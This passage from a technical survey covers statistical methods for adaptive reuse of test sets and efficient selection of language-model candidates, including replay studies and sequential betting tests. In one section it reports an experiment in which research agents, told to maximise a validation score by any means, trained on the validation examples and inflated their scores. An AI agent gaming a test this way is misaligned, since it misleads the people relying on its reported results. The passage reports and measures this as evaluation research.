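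A stricter version of the Ladder reports only whether a submission beats the best so far. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) derives an error bound for this version by counting the possible sequences of answers. With 50 submissions and a limit of seven improvements, the seventh improvement can arrive in about 14 million ways. The bound depends on this count only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly as the count rises. With 5,000 items, the bound is 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh, compared with 11.9 and 23.5 points for 200 items.

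The table compares these methods for 150 candidates, an error of at most 0.05 and 95% confidence, using the constants in the proofs:

| Method | Items needed | Scores covered |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates fixed in advance | 1,740 | All |
| Fresh items for each candidate | 261,000 | All |
| Thresholdout, ten corrections | 58 million | All, until the budget runs out |
| Ladder | about 300,000 | Best so far |
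| Yes-or-no answers, at most seven improvements | 5,800 | Each new best |

With 150 candidates, the Ladder's guarantee requires at least as many test items as using fresh items for each candidate, but the number the Ladder needs hardly rises as candidates are added. Letting an agent learn from a test while keeping a guarantee takes by far the fewest items when the agent receives only yes-or-no answers.

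Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, uses yes-or-no answers to decide whether a new version of a system should replace the current one. The agent proposing candidates learns only which one was promoted, if any, and REUSE divides the allowed error among all possible promotion histories. If the agent proposes one candidate per round and three of the first 50 are promoted, those promotions could have fallen in 19,600 combinations of rounds. After further divisions for the round and the number of promotions, candidate 51 gets an error allowance of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. If it disagrees with the current version on 30 of 200 prompts, it could win all 30 and still not pass. With 10,000 prompts and the same rate of disagreement, it would need a true improvement of about 2.7 percentage points.

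### A search set and a confirmation sample

A two-stage design avoids most of this accounting. The agent can use one set of prompts, the search set, any number of times, and the team scores only the final winner on a separate confirmation sample. An ordinary confidence interval for the confirmation score is valid however badly the agent has overfitted the search set.

The size of the confirmation sample depends on the precision the team wants. For a winner that passes about 70% of prompts, a 95% interval of ±0.05 takes about 320 prompts, ±0.03 takes about 900, and ±0.02 takes about 2,000. Estimating the winner's improvement over the baseline to within 0.03 takes about 640 prompts if the two models disagree on 15% of them. These samples would use a small part of a budget of 30,000 scored responses, but prompts may be scarcer. A team with 1,100 prompts that reserves 900 for confirmation has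 only 200 left to guide the search.

The confirmation sample loses its value if the team uses it repeatedly. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) warns that a holdout becomes part of the search once researchers consult it repeatedly and revise their method in response. Suppose ten successive winners are no better than the baseline, and the team tests each one at the 5% level. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one false success would be 40%. If the agent also learns from the scores, the confirmation sample becomes a second search set, which machine-learning researchers call a validation set.

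A team can reuse the same confirmation sample for a few attempts if the agent learns only that the previous winner failed. Until the first success, every result has been "fail", so there is only one possible history and each attempt is effectively fixed in advance. The team can therefore plan for five attempts, each tested at the 1% level, and stop at the first pass. It needs new prompts to continue after that.

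He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, argue that all automated research should separate guiding the search from judging its results. They compare this to fuzz testing, in which software engineers feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs. The engineers guide the search by measuring how much of the code each input reaches, and use a separate check to decide whether the program has a bug. He, Wang and colleagues want an easily computed progress signal to steer the research agent, and a protected validator that returns a verdict but never a score.

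As evidence, He and colleagues cite an analysis of agents on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning contests. The agents submitted the solution with the best validation score. Submitting the one with the best test score would have raised the share of contests in which they won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. This gap overstates the loss from choosing by validation score, because the solution with the best test score also owes part of its rank to luck. The mathematics of reuse is a stronger reason for the separation. He and colleagues present the claim that protected validation reduces false discoveries as a prediction to test.

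The software also has to enforce this separation. An agent that can open the confirmation file may train on it, perhaps by accident. Sargsyan's design freezes each candidate before testing it on its own set of validation data. Sargsyan also built a sandbox that does not contain those data while the agent's code runs. The sandbox can't protect a public benchmark that the agent can get from a software library.

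### Averages from an adaptive search

Even with fixed candidates, a team should be careful about quoting average scores from an adaptive search. Nie, Tian and colleagues prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) that if a method gives more samples to candidates that are doing well, each candidate's average is too low in expectation. A candidate with a lucky start gets more samples, which bring its average back towards its true value, while one with an unlucky start gets few or no further samples, so its average stays low.

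In the smallest example, a team samples two candidates once each, then gives a third sample to the one that did better, or to the first if they tie. If both have a true mean of 0.70, their expected sample averages are only 0.63 and 0.67. But the higher of the two averages has an expected value of 0.88, so a team that reported it would greatly overstate the winner's true mean.

Shin and colleagues explain how both can be true. For any fixed candidate, the bias of its average equals minus the covariance between that average and the number of samples, divided by the expected number of samples. Sampling promising candidates more makes the covariance positive and the bias negative. Stopping as soon as a candidate looks good has the opposite effect. If a team samples a candidate with a true mean of 0.70 until its first pass, its expected average is 0.83. Choosing the candidate with the highest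 average adds upward bias. Shin and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to tell practitioners simply that adaptive data have a negative bias.

There are several ways to avoid the problem:

- **Confidence sequences** that cover all the fixed candidates together need no correction.
- **Paired draws** take two samples each time, one to steer the search and one to estimate the mean. The estimate is unbiased but uses only half the data. In short simulations by Nie and colleagues, its mean squared error was 1 to 35% higher than that of the ordinary average.
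- **Conditional likelihood** corrects the average using the known sampling rule. It removed 82 to 98% of the bias in the same simulations and also reduced the mean squared error, but it requires adding noise to the sampling decisions.
- **Weighting by the inverse of the sampling probability** is unbiased, but its mean squared error was two to four times as high.

A confirmation sample is simpler than any of these if the team only needs the winner's score.

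### Overfitting in practice

One objection is that machine-learning researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years with little apparent harm. Bertran and colleagues summarise the evidence. When researchers built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy fell, but improvements on the old tests largely carried over to the new ones. A study of more than a hundred Kaggle contests found little substantial overfitting. In the contest Blum and Hardt examined, which had 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams, the leading entries did no worse on the private test than on the public one.

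There are good reasons why ordinary research overfits reused test items less than in the worst case. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who check only whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect following the Ladder. Competing models also tend to make the same mistakes, so they have fewer independent chances to score well by luck. Bertran and colleagues propose that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words, so they can't contain much information about a particular test.

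One test of this idea used research agents built on Claude Opus. On eight tasks, from image recognition to reward modelling, the agents' validation scores stayed close to their scores on held-out data, even after up to several hundred attempts. For 38 of 41 record-setting models, a fresh agent that received only the training data and a 32-token description of the method came within 5% of the original score or beat it. Agents that got only yes-or-no feedback, the easiest remedy in the table to apply, did as well as those that saw full scores.

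Sun and colleagues also found only mild overfitting in live searches for a better classifier. Each search ran for 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round. With 2,000 test items, promoting the best-scoring proposal each time improved the final classifier by 7.04 points, and the test overstated this improvement by 0.43 points. About 19% of the promotions were false, meaning they brought no improvement on separate data. REUSE made no false promotions in 30 searches and improved the classifier by 7.02 points. A Bonferroni rule that ignores adaptive dependence also made no false promotions, but it improved the classifier by only 2.35 points. The Bonferroni rule divided its error allowance evenly among 1,600 possible comparisons, while REUSE gave 50 times as much to each of the first eight candidates, when large improvements were easiest to find. Most of the false promotions therefore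 seem to have come from weak standards of evidence rather than adaptation to the test.

These results are reassuring for searches with large tests and agents that see only scores. The validation sets in Bertran and colleagues' experiments had at least 5,000 items. Chance errors are five times as large with 200 prompts as with 5,000, so an agent has much more noise to fit on a small safety test.

Access to individual test items is a greater danger. When Bertran and colleagues let agents see the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, many trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. At all 38, a fresh agent working from a 128-token description failed to reproduce the validation score, compared with only 6 of the other 64. A team that has no prompts left for a confirmation sample could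 check its winner for overfitting in the same way.

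## Replay studies: best-arm algorithms on stored language-model scores

The error bounds for best-arm algorithms are too loose to predict how often an algorithm will pick the wrong language model on a real benchmark, so researchers usually measure this with a replay. They score every candidate on every item and store the results in a table, with a row for each candidate and a column for each item. The algorithm starts with all the scores hidden and reveals one cell at a time until its budget runs out. The researchers then check whether the candidate it picks has the highest mean in the full table. They can repeat the search hundreds of times with different random draws without running the models again.

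### The BanditEval tables

Zhou and colleagues built six such tables for a project called BanditEval. Hardness in this list is the sum of 1/gap² over all candidates except the best:

| Candidates | Benchmark | Items | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 154 language models | AlpacaEval | 805 | 966 |
| The same models without GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval | 805 | 4,462 |
| 103 combinations of model and settings | PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,000 | 10,273 |
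| 122 combinations of model and settings | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,000 | 20,562 |
| 177 prompts for one model | PIQA | 1,546 | 66,284 |
| 205 prompts for one model | GSM8K | 784 | 107,445 |

The two sets of prompts are the hardest, probably because one model performs similarly whichever prompt it gets. AlpacaEval is easy because GPT-4 Turbo is the clear winner, but its lead is less reassuring because it also grades the answers.

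Zhou and colleagues tested UCB-E and a new version of it that predicts the covered cells using low-rank factorisation. In its simplest form, this method gives each candidate a strength and each item an easiness, and predicts each score as their product. If candidate A scored 0.8 on one item and 0.4 on another, and candidate B scored 0.6 on the first, the prediction for B on the second is 0.6 × 0.4/0.8 = 0.3. If real scores followed this pattern exactly, 988 of the 160,720 cells in the table of GSM8K prompts would be enough to work out the rest.

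The algorithm cannot predict real scores exactly, so it also estimates how far to trust each prediction. It reveals 5% of the stored scores at random and fits 64 models, each with some of the known scores left out. It treats a score as uncertain when the 64 predictions disagree. It then picks the candidate with the highest predicted mean plus an uncertainty bonus, and tests it on the items where its score is most uncertain.

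In 50 trials on AlpacaEval without GPT-4 Turbo, both algorithms always found a best model after uncovering 8% of the table, while methods that sampled at random needed 80 to 90%. Zhou and colleagues report that their algorithms find the best candidate with 5 to 15% of the usual evaluations. That range is slightly optimistic, because the share needed to succeed in every trial was just under 5% on the easiest table and more than 20% on the hardest.

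Prediction helped only on the hard tables. The low-rank version needed about 10 percentage points less of the budget than UCB-E on the two sets of prompts, but 2 to 3 points more on the easy tables. Most of the gain seems to have come from choosing informative items, since a variant that used the predicted means but picked items at random did much worse on the GSM8K prompts.

UCB-E was also easier to tune than its theory suggests. With a budget of 10% of the cells, the theoretical value of its constant a would be about 9 for the easiest table and 0.1 for the hardest, but a = 1 worked best on all six tables in the replays.

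TRIPLE, another system from 2024, applies best-arm identification to prompt selection. It combines successive halving with a model that predicts each candidate's final score, as Xie, He and Cao explain in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026).

### Correcting the predictions

Predicted scores can mislead a search if they are consistently too high or too low for one candidate. The PULSE algorithm addresses this with the same kind of correction as CELEUS (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026, *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*).

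Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and a candidate has passed 35 of its first 50. The low-rank model predicts a score of 0.8 on each of the other 150. Treating those predictions as real scores gives a mean of (35 + 120)/200 = 0.775. If the candidate would pass 70% of the remaining questions, its true mean is 0.70.

PULSE asks one of the 150 remaining questions at random and multiplies the prediction error by 150, because that question represents all of them. A pass moves the estimate to 0.925 and a fail moves it to 0.175. With 70% passes and 30% fails, the estimates average exactly 0.70. Single estimates vary widely, so PULSE averages many of them, asks questions in batches of 64, and is designed to give the predictions less weight when they have been poor. At the ideal weight, predictions that correlate at 0.7 with the real scores roughly halve the variance.

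Tolochinsky and colleagues replayed the scores of about 4,400 models on 21,500 questions. They learned the questions' characteristics from the older half of the models, then searched for the best model in the newer half or in a subset of 1,000 models from that half. To find the best model 95% of the time, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer model calls than UCB-E. Uncorrected predictions did worst at every budget, even worse than using no predictions. This fits Zhou and colleagues' result that predicted means help little unless the items are chosen carefully.

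PULSE needs other models' past scores on the same questions. A team that has just written a safety test won't have these scores, though it could accumulate them from its own earlier candidates.

### Testing all survivors on the same items

UCB-E and PULSE usually test different candidates on different items, so one candidate can score lower because its items were harder. *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* (Lyu, Nejma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy, Synchronized Successive Rejects, which works like ordinary successive rejects but tests all the remaining candidates on the same items.

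If two candidates with true means of 0.75 and 0.70 are each scored on 200 separate random prompts, the better one scores lower about 13% of the time. If they get the same 200 prompts and disagree on 15% of them, this falls to about 3%. Lyu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a method that has no parameters to tune. The guarantee reflects this benefit of shared prompts and becomes stronger the more similar the models are.

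In replays on 15 standard benchmarks, SySRs had the lowest average error rate of the methods Lyu and colleagues compared, and the smallest worst-case budget for reliably finding the best model. They report that it can cut the evaluation needed to find the best model by a factor of three.

The effect is just as large in the running example, with one candidate at 0.75, 149 at 0.70 and 30,000 samples. The table gives the approximate chance of picking the best one:

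| Method | Independent errors | Same prompts, 15% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 14% | 46% |
| Sequential halving | 45% | 73% |

When candidates' errors overlap this much, sharing prompts helps about as much as elimination does, and it adds no samples. However, halving needs 4,620 different prompts to reach these figures, while equal allocation needs 200.

### Weighing information against cost

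All these methods need a budget set in advance and treat every evaluation as equally expensive. Xie and colleagues' GittinsEval accounts for how much each candidate costs to evaluate and can determine when to stop testing. It gives each candidate a Gittins index, which is the score a fully tested rival would need to make further testing of that candidate not worthwhile.

Suppose candidate A has answered every item and scored 0.75. Candidate B has one batch left, after which its final score will be 0.60 or 0.80 with equal probability. The batch costs as much as the team would pay for 0.01 of score. If a rival has score x, finishing B and choosing the better candidate yields 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5x − 0.01 on average. This equals x when x is 0.78, so B's index is 0.78. Because B's index is above A's score of 0.75, GittinsEval tests B. If the batch cost 0.05 instead, B's index would be 0.70, and GittinsEval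 would stop and choose A.

When many batches remain, the algorithm finds the index by working backwards from the last batch. It does this once, before the search starts, so each later decision needs only a lookup and a subtraction. The index is higher for candidates that look good, have uncertain scores, or take few resources to test. GittinsEval stops when a fully tested candidate has the highest index.

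A team may have to choose before any candidate has answered every item, so GittinsEval has a separate rule that recommends the candidate with the highest estimated mean minus one standard deviation. For example, suppose that on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, one candidate has passed all of its first 8 and another has passed 60 of 80. Starting from Xie and colleagues' general prior, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimates are 0.78 ± 0.13 and 0.73 ± 0.05. Subtracting the standard deviations gives 0.65 and 0.68, so the rule recommends the second candidate. This penalty reduced regret early in the search and does not affect which candidate the algorithm tests next.

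The policy provably achieves the highest expected score, after subtracting the cost of testing, if scores are normally distributed, candidates are independent and the team may choose only a fully tested candidate. Xie and colleagues stress that this guarantee does not limit the chance of a wrong choice on a real table.

In the replays, GittinsEval often reached a simple regret close to zero at 1 to 2% of the cost of full evaluation, and its stopping rule usually triggered at 1 to 10%. On the GSM8K table with 122 candidates, 1% of the cells is an average of ten answers per candidate, which is far too few to rank them all but can be enough to find one nearly as good as the best.

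### The methods on the same data

Xie and colleagues ran GittinsEval, UCB-E, the low-rank version of UCB-E and SySRs on three of the BanditEval benchmarks. GittinsEval generally matched or beat the others at low budgets. Thompson sampling, an older Bayesian method, did about as well as GittinsEval on GSM8K and PIQA when every evaluation cost the same.

The differences were larger on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, where each subject had 1,500 candidates made from 15 models and 100 prompt templates. GittinsEval clearly beat UCB-E and SySRs at low budgets, probably in part because UCB-E has to try every candidate before it can compare them. On subjects with up to 150 questions, one batch of two questions per candidate uses at least 1.3% of the table. GittinsEval can leave a candidate untested if that candidate's index never becomes the highest. PBGI and BOHB, two more general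 methods for searching over configurations, sometimes had even lower regret on subjects with few questions.

These results are compatible with Lyu and colleagues' finding that SySRs makes the fewest errors. Lyu and colleagues measured how often a method picks the best model, while Xie and colleagues measured simple regret, which hardly rises when a method picks a model nearly as good as the best one.

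GittinsEval also had an advantage that a new search would lack. Xie and colleagues based the prior for the stronger of its two versions on average scores from the same tables they tested it on, and they chose the setting that trades score against cost after trials on these benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues chose a = 1 for UCB-E because it did best on their six tables. SySRs has no such settings, so its results are the least likely to depend on tuning.

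For many searches, successive halving or successive rejects is enough. *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (2026) describes successive rejects as still competitive with much newer methods. A team that uses halving should keep each candidate's earlier scores, as successive rejects does, and give all survivors the same prompts. More elaborate methods are unlikely to save enough to justify the extra work when the budget is fixed, prices are similar and there are about a hundred candidates. They make more sense with thousands of candidates, large differences in price, or a useful history of scores.

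Halving also suits teams that run evaluations in large batches. Zhou and colleagues' low-rank algorithm did much worse when they increased its batch size from 32 to 128, because it could adjust to new scores less often.

### Rankings and the choice of items to label

Sometimes a team wants to rank the top few candidates. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, study this problem for human-graded machine translation. They measure success with a rank correlation that weights the top of the list more heavily, and they sample each model in proportion to 1/rank. With 20 models, the current leader gets 28% of the evaluations, the second 14% and the last 1.4%, whereas equal allocation would give each 5%.

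This rule follows from the variance of a model's mean score, which is σ²/n after n evaluations. If uncertainty about a model matters in proportion to a weight ω, the best allocation minimises the sum of ωσ²/n over all models for a fixed total number of evaluations. Each model's n is then proportional to √ω, so weights of 1/rank² make n proportional to 1/rank.

The rule ignores how far apart the models are, so it keeps testing a leader that is already well ahead. Zouhar and colleagues therefore also propose testing the model whose next score would most increase confidence in the ranking. In simulations on translation data, dynamic allocation ranked the top models better than equal allocation. Zouhar and colleagues also prove that UCB, a standard bandit method, may never find the full ranking, however large the budget.

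When model answers are cheap and grading is expensive, a team can collect every candidate's answers first and then choose which items to grade. Researchers call this active model selection. Suppose two models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and give the same answer to 850 of them. Only the other 150 can affect which model is ahead, so the team can find the winner on all 1,000 by asking an expert to answer just those. With more candidates, unanimous answers become rarer, and the team has to guess which items will best separate the leaders.

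Items chosen this way are not a random sample, so a candidate's average on them does not estimate its pass rate. Testing the hardest items first causes a similar problem, because candidates dropped early have scores only on hard items. Zouhar and colleagues correct for this by estimating each model's quality and each item's difficulty, predicting the missing scores, and comparing all models on the full set.

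### Whether cheaper tests change the conclusions

A replay checks only whether an evaluation that uses fewer resources picks the same winner. In *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) examined a wider range of conclusions. They tested three models on BBQ and BBQ-V, two social bias tests with about 2,000 questions each, then repeated the tests using fewer resources. They did not drop weak models early, but their results are relevant to any method that judges candidates on a few items.

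| Change | Effect on accuracy | GPU energy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | At most 0.35 points | Lower in five of six settings |
| 8-bit model weights | At most 0.75 points | 1.8 to 4.3 times as high |
| 4-bit model weights | 2.4 to 7.05 points lower in five of six settings | About the same |
| Half the questions | From 0.32 points lower to 1.28 higher | About half |

The three models ranked in the same order by accuracy on BBQ under every change. Conclusions about particular kinds of question were less stable. With 4-bit weights, one model lost 14.4 points on questions that contain enough information to answer and almost nothing on ambiguous ones. Another lost 9.1 points on ambiguous questions and nothing on the rest. The best model's lead over the second fell from 2.9 points to 0.3.

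El Kady and colleagues also scored the models on five different halves of each test and on five subsets that each had about an eighth of the questions. In all 18 comparisons, covering three measures for three models on two tests, results varied more between the small subsets than between the halves. For one model on BBQ-V, accuracy on the small subsets had a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

Agreement between subsets can also give false confidence. On BBQ, the best model averaged 93.1% on the five half-size subsets, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but it scored 91.8% on the full test. The subsets overlapped, so they shared much of the same error. El Kady and colleagues recommend keeping the full benchmark for final claims, and a team that eliminates candidates early could still run its finalists on the full benchmark.

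### What a replay leaves out

Repl studies treat the model with the highest score on the full table as the right answer, although the full table covers only a sample of items. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tested 13 models on the same 413 questions. The top two passed 42.9% and 40.0%. The leader passed 52 questions that the runner-up failed, and the runner-up passed 39 that the leader failed, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.17). Only 2 of the 12 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking differed significantly.

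For someone with no prior opinion about the top two models, these results leave about a 9% chance that the runner-up is really better. The chance that another 413 questions would reverse their order is about 17%. But a replay that accepts only the top scorer would count every choice of the runner-up as an error. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 questions and argues that claims about which model is better need paired scores and a correction for the number of comparisons.

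The problem is worse for a small safety test. In the running example with independent errors, scoring all 150 candidates on all 200 prompts finds the truly best one only 14% of the time. A replay on that table would give full evaluation a success rate of 100%, because it treats the table's top scorer as the correct answer. An algorithm that agreed with the table in 95% of trials would look excellent, but most of those agreements would be on the wrong candidate.

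Zhou and colleagues count a choice as correct if its score is within 0.001 or 0.01 of the best, or if a paired test cannot distinguish the two. On the table with 784 questions, a tolerance of 0.01 allows a difference of up to seven questions. Tolochinsky and colleagues accept only the single best model, but they built their sets of 1,000 models so that the best one leads by about 0.01, 0.02 or 0.03. Success rates from the two studies are therefore not comparable. Xie and colleagues report simple regret, which needs no cut-off.

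Stored answers also leave out some of the randomness of a live test, because the same model might answer differently on a second run. Xie and colleagues partly account for this by averaging their GSM8K and PIQA results over several independently generated tables.

A bigger difference from automated research is that the candidates in a table do not change in response to the scores. Zhou and colleagues list the table's fixed size as a limitation, since new candidates can arrive during a real search. Replays therefore do not test how well an algorithm performs when an agent uses earlier scores to design new candidates.

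These replays measure whether the algorithm picks the best candidate and, if not, how far its pick scores below the best. They do not test whether the winner beats a baseline or measure how much its reported score overstates its true mean. They also count only the compute used for scoring. A search over prompts or existing models uses little other compute, but a search over training methods has to train each candidate before scoring it, so skipping 90% of the evaluations may save only a small part of the total.

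## Trials of sequential tests on language-model evaluations

In 2026 several research teams applied betting tests and confidence sequences to language-model scores to measure how many samples these methods save and how often they are wrong. Most teams fed the methods existing or simulated scores one at a time, so they could count the errors.

### Estimating one model's score

*CELEUS* estimates a model's average score on a large pool of questions from as few labels as possible. Its trials covered three pools of 68,000 to 128,000 questions. Each run stopped when the 95% interval was 5 points wide.

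| Method | SST-2 (film reviews) | MMLU | AG News (news topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard betting intervals | 6,889 | 8,144 | 15,336 |
| CELEUS without predictions | 3,844 | 5,110 | 8,298 |
| CELEUS | 3,156 | 3,242 | 5,840 |

The figures are median numbers of labels. The full version of CELEUS needed 54 to 62% fewer labels than standard betting intervals. The version without predictions, which picks questions uniformly at random, achieved 62 to 82% of this saving, so most of the saving came from the way CELEUS builds its interval.

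In 50,000 runs on simulated data, the interval at the stopping point missed the true value 2.1% of the time, within the allowed 5%. The interval from Cer-Eval, an older method, missed it 16.1% of the time. Cer-Eval groups the questions to reduce variance, but it uses the same scores to choose the groups and calculate the interval.

CELEUS saved less in its one safety trial, in which a classifier scored the toxicity of a model's continuations of 99,442 prompts. It needed 529 scores instead of about 746, or 29% fewer, but its developers had chosen the setting it used by trying five values on the same prompts. The average toxicity was only 0.047, so a team could not use an interval 0.05 wide to tell whether a new training method had halved the toxicity.

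CELEUS also saves only labels. To choose questions on the three benchmarks, it needs the model's output for every question in the pool. If those outputs already exist, the extra computation is worthwhile when obtaining a label takes the equivalent of more than about 1 to 3 milliseconds of computing time, as any human label does. If generating the outputs is the main expense, the version without predictions is probably the better choice.

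Hsu and Shekhar tested similar intervals on a set of 500 questions, with an allowed error of 5%. They used earlier models' records on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to predict which questions a new model would get right, and simulated five kinds of new model. No rule for choosing questions was best for all five, and choosing them uniformly at random was often competitive. Even when the true chance of a correct answer to each question was known, a rule designed to make betting wealth grow fastest did much worse than random choice.

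The observed coverage was consistent with 95%, but each kind of model had only 16 runs. A method with a true error rate of 10% would make no errors in 16 runs 19% of the time. Hsu and Shekhar also warn that their software is not valid in general, because it tests only a grid of possible scores and can miss values between them. The CELEUS experiments also used a grid, although its developers describe a stricter version that keeps the guarantee.

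### Leaderboards that people check repeatedly

In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked their ranking 200 times as results came in. Standard methods for ranking models, with a nominal error rate of 5%, produced at least one false statement in 30 to 51% of runs.

Their alternative starts with every possible ordering of the models, including ties. For each pair of models, it tracks one betting wealth that measures the evidence that the first is better and another that measures the evidence that the second is better. It permanently discards an ordering when the average wealth behind the claims that ordering contradicts reaches 20. The leaderboard reports only what all the remaining orderings agree on.

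Suppose there are three models, and the wealth is 80 for "A is better than B", 40 for "A is better than C" and close to zero for the other four claims. A three-way tie contradicts all six claims, whose average wealth is 120/6 = 20, which is enough for the method to discard it. The method also discards an ordering that ties A and B above C, because it contradicts four claims with an average wealth of 80/4 = 20. The evidence is at least as strong against every other ordering that doesn't put A above B, so the leaderboard can show A as better than B. A Bonferroni correction for the six claims would require a wealth of 120 for that claim alone.

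The chance that the leaderboard ever contains a false statement is at most 5%, however often people check it. Testing of a model can stop as soon as it is clear, for example, whether the model is in the top three. At a single planned check halfway through the benchmark, the method confirmed about as many differences as the strongest standard procedure. But the list of models must be fixed in advance, and nobody may choose questions in response to the scores.

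A full ranking is also more than most screens need. With 150 candidates there are 22,350 ordered pairs, and a Bonferroni correction would require a wealth of 447,000 for each. In the earlier example with a win rate of 75%, reaching that wealth takes about 161 decisive prompts per pair, compared with 99 to test each candidate against the baseline. Khosravi and Huo's method confirms everything that Bonferroni does and sometimes more, but it still has to control errors across all those comparisons.

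Gao and colleagues deal with randomness in the models' answers by running the whole benchmark several times. They compared ten models on four benchmarks. On GSM8K, 9 of the 20 runs each gave a different ranking from the one over all 20, always because three closely matched models changed places. Their method confirmed which model was better in 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs, 67% fewer runs than the best competing method needed.

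In simulations, Gao and colleagues' method kept the familywise error rate within its limit. Some competing methods, which treat benchmark questions as a stream of independent random draws, exceeded it. On real benchmarks, they also reported differences when a model was compared with itself. One cause is that scores from the same multi-turn conversation depend on each other. Gao and colleagues combine such scores into a block and bet on it in proportion to its size. Their conclusions apply only to the questions in the benchmark, whereas Khosravi and Huo's can extend to a wider population if the questions are random draws from it.

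### Audits in which the tester picks the next prompt

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues let an auditor follow up on failures. Their first test, described earlier, can show that a model falls below a minimum pass rate on some sizeable group of prompts. They use a second test when the auditor finds no such group. Its null hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will find a weak group within a set search period and keep testing weak groups from then on. Rejecting this hypothesis means that the model has passed the audit.

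Passing a model takes more evidence than failing it. With a minimum pass rate of 90%, each pass can multiply the auditor's wealth by at most 1/0.9, even if the auditor bets that the model will never fail. The auditor therefore needs at least 29 passes in a row after the search period to reach a wealth of 20. In the earlier example, where each failure tripled the wealth, three failures in a row were enough to fail the model.

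A pass is evidence about this auditor's strategy and only indirectly about the model. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that a pass shows the model has no weak group only as the search period grows without limit, and only if the auditor is certain to find a weak group eventually when one exists. They warn against claiming general robustness based on a weak auditor. In their experiments, the tests kept false alarms within the allowed rate and sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 prompts. This is a realistic size, since practitioners often use hand-picked tests of 10 to 50 cases.

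### SOLD: deciding whether to keep an update

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) proposes SOLD, a test for deciding whether to keep a newly retrained model. People label one prompt at a time until SOLD can classify the update as an improvement, a deterioration or a negligible change.

A prompt counts as 1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. When both versions give the same final answer, the prompt counts as 0, so it needs no label. The average over the pool of prompts is the change in accuracy. With a tolerance of 0.05, the new version is better if the change is above 0.05, worse if it is below −0.05, and negligibly different if it is in between.

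SOLD runs four betting tests on the same labels. They look for evidence that the change is

- above 0.05,
- below −0.05,
- below 0.05,
- above −0.05.

SOLD decides "improved" if the first test succeeds, "worsened" if the second succeeds, and "negligible" if both of the others succeed. A test succeeds when its wealth reaches 40, so its chance of a false success is at most 2.5%. If the true change is 0.08, SOLD can be wrong only if a test falsely shows that the change is below −0.05 or below 0.05. The chance of a wrong decision is therefore at most 5%, whenever the team stops.

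Before anyone labels a prompt, an AI judge estimates the probability of each of the three outcomes for every prompt in the pool. The average of its predictions gives a first estimate of the change, which human labels then correct, much as PULSE corrects its predicted scores. Suppose the judge predicts an average change of 0.08, and on one prompt it predicts 0.9 but the human label is 0. If the team picks prompts uniformly at random, the corrected estimate from that label is 0.08 + (0 − 0.9) = −0.82. These estimates average to the true change even if the judge tends to overstate the gain, as it will when it shares the biases of the signal that trained the update.

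The judge's predictions also determine which prompts people label. Like CELEUS, SOLD divides each correction by the prompt's probability of being picked, which SOLD expresses relative to uniform sampling.

### Why minimum-variance sampling can fail

Teams usually choose which prompts to label by Neyman allocation, which minimises the variance of the estimate. It rarely selects prompts on which the judge is confident, because their labels will probably change the estimate little. This makes sense when the team fixes the number of labels in advance, but it can work badly in a betting test.

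Suppose that on half the prompts the judge assigns a 99% chance that only the new version is right and a 0.5% chance to each of the other outcomes, so its prediction is 0.985. On the other half, it assigns each version a 40% chance of being the only one that is right, so its prediction is 0. Neyman allocation picks a prompt from the first half about a sixth as often as one from the second, and about 0.30 times as often as uniform sampling would. If a sampled prompt from the first half scores −1, the correction is −1.985/0.30, or about −6.6.

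Each label multiplies wealth by 1 + λ(estimate − tolerance), where λ is the bet. Wealth must never become negative, so λ has to be small enough to prevent this at the lowest possible estimate, even if that estimate never occurs. With a tolerance of 0.05, the largest safe λ is 0.16 under Neyman allocation and 0.65 under uniform sampling. If the judge's probabilities are right, the estimates average 0.49, so wealth can grow on average by at most about 7% per label under Neyman allocation and 29% under uniform sampling.

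A more confident judge makes this worse, because Neyman allocation picks the confident prompts even less often. Zhou, Xie and Liu simulated 3,000 prompts with a true change of 0.07 and a tolerance of 0.05. When the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%, the number of labels Neyman allocation needed rose from 1,426 to 2,743. With the more accurate judge, SOLD needed 518. SOLD picks every prompt at least in proportion to how far the outcome could fall below the prediction. In the example, this minimum is about twice as high for prompts where the judge is confident.

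The table shows how many labels the other methods needed relative to SOLD, averaged over 40 simulated settings and over eight tests on MMLU-Pro. All the methods use the same decision rule and bets.

| Method | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SOLD | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Judge's predictions, uniform sampling | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Judge's predictions, half Neyman and half uniform | 1.64 | 1.82 |
| No judge, uniform sampling | 2.45 | 5.41 |
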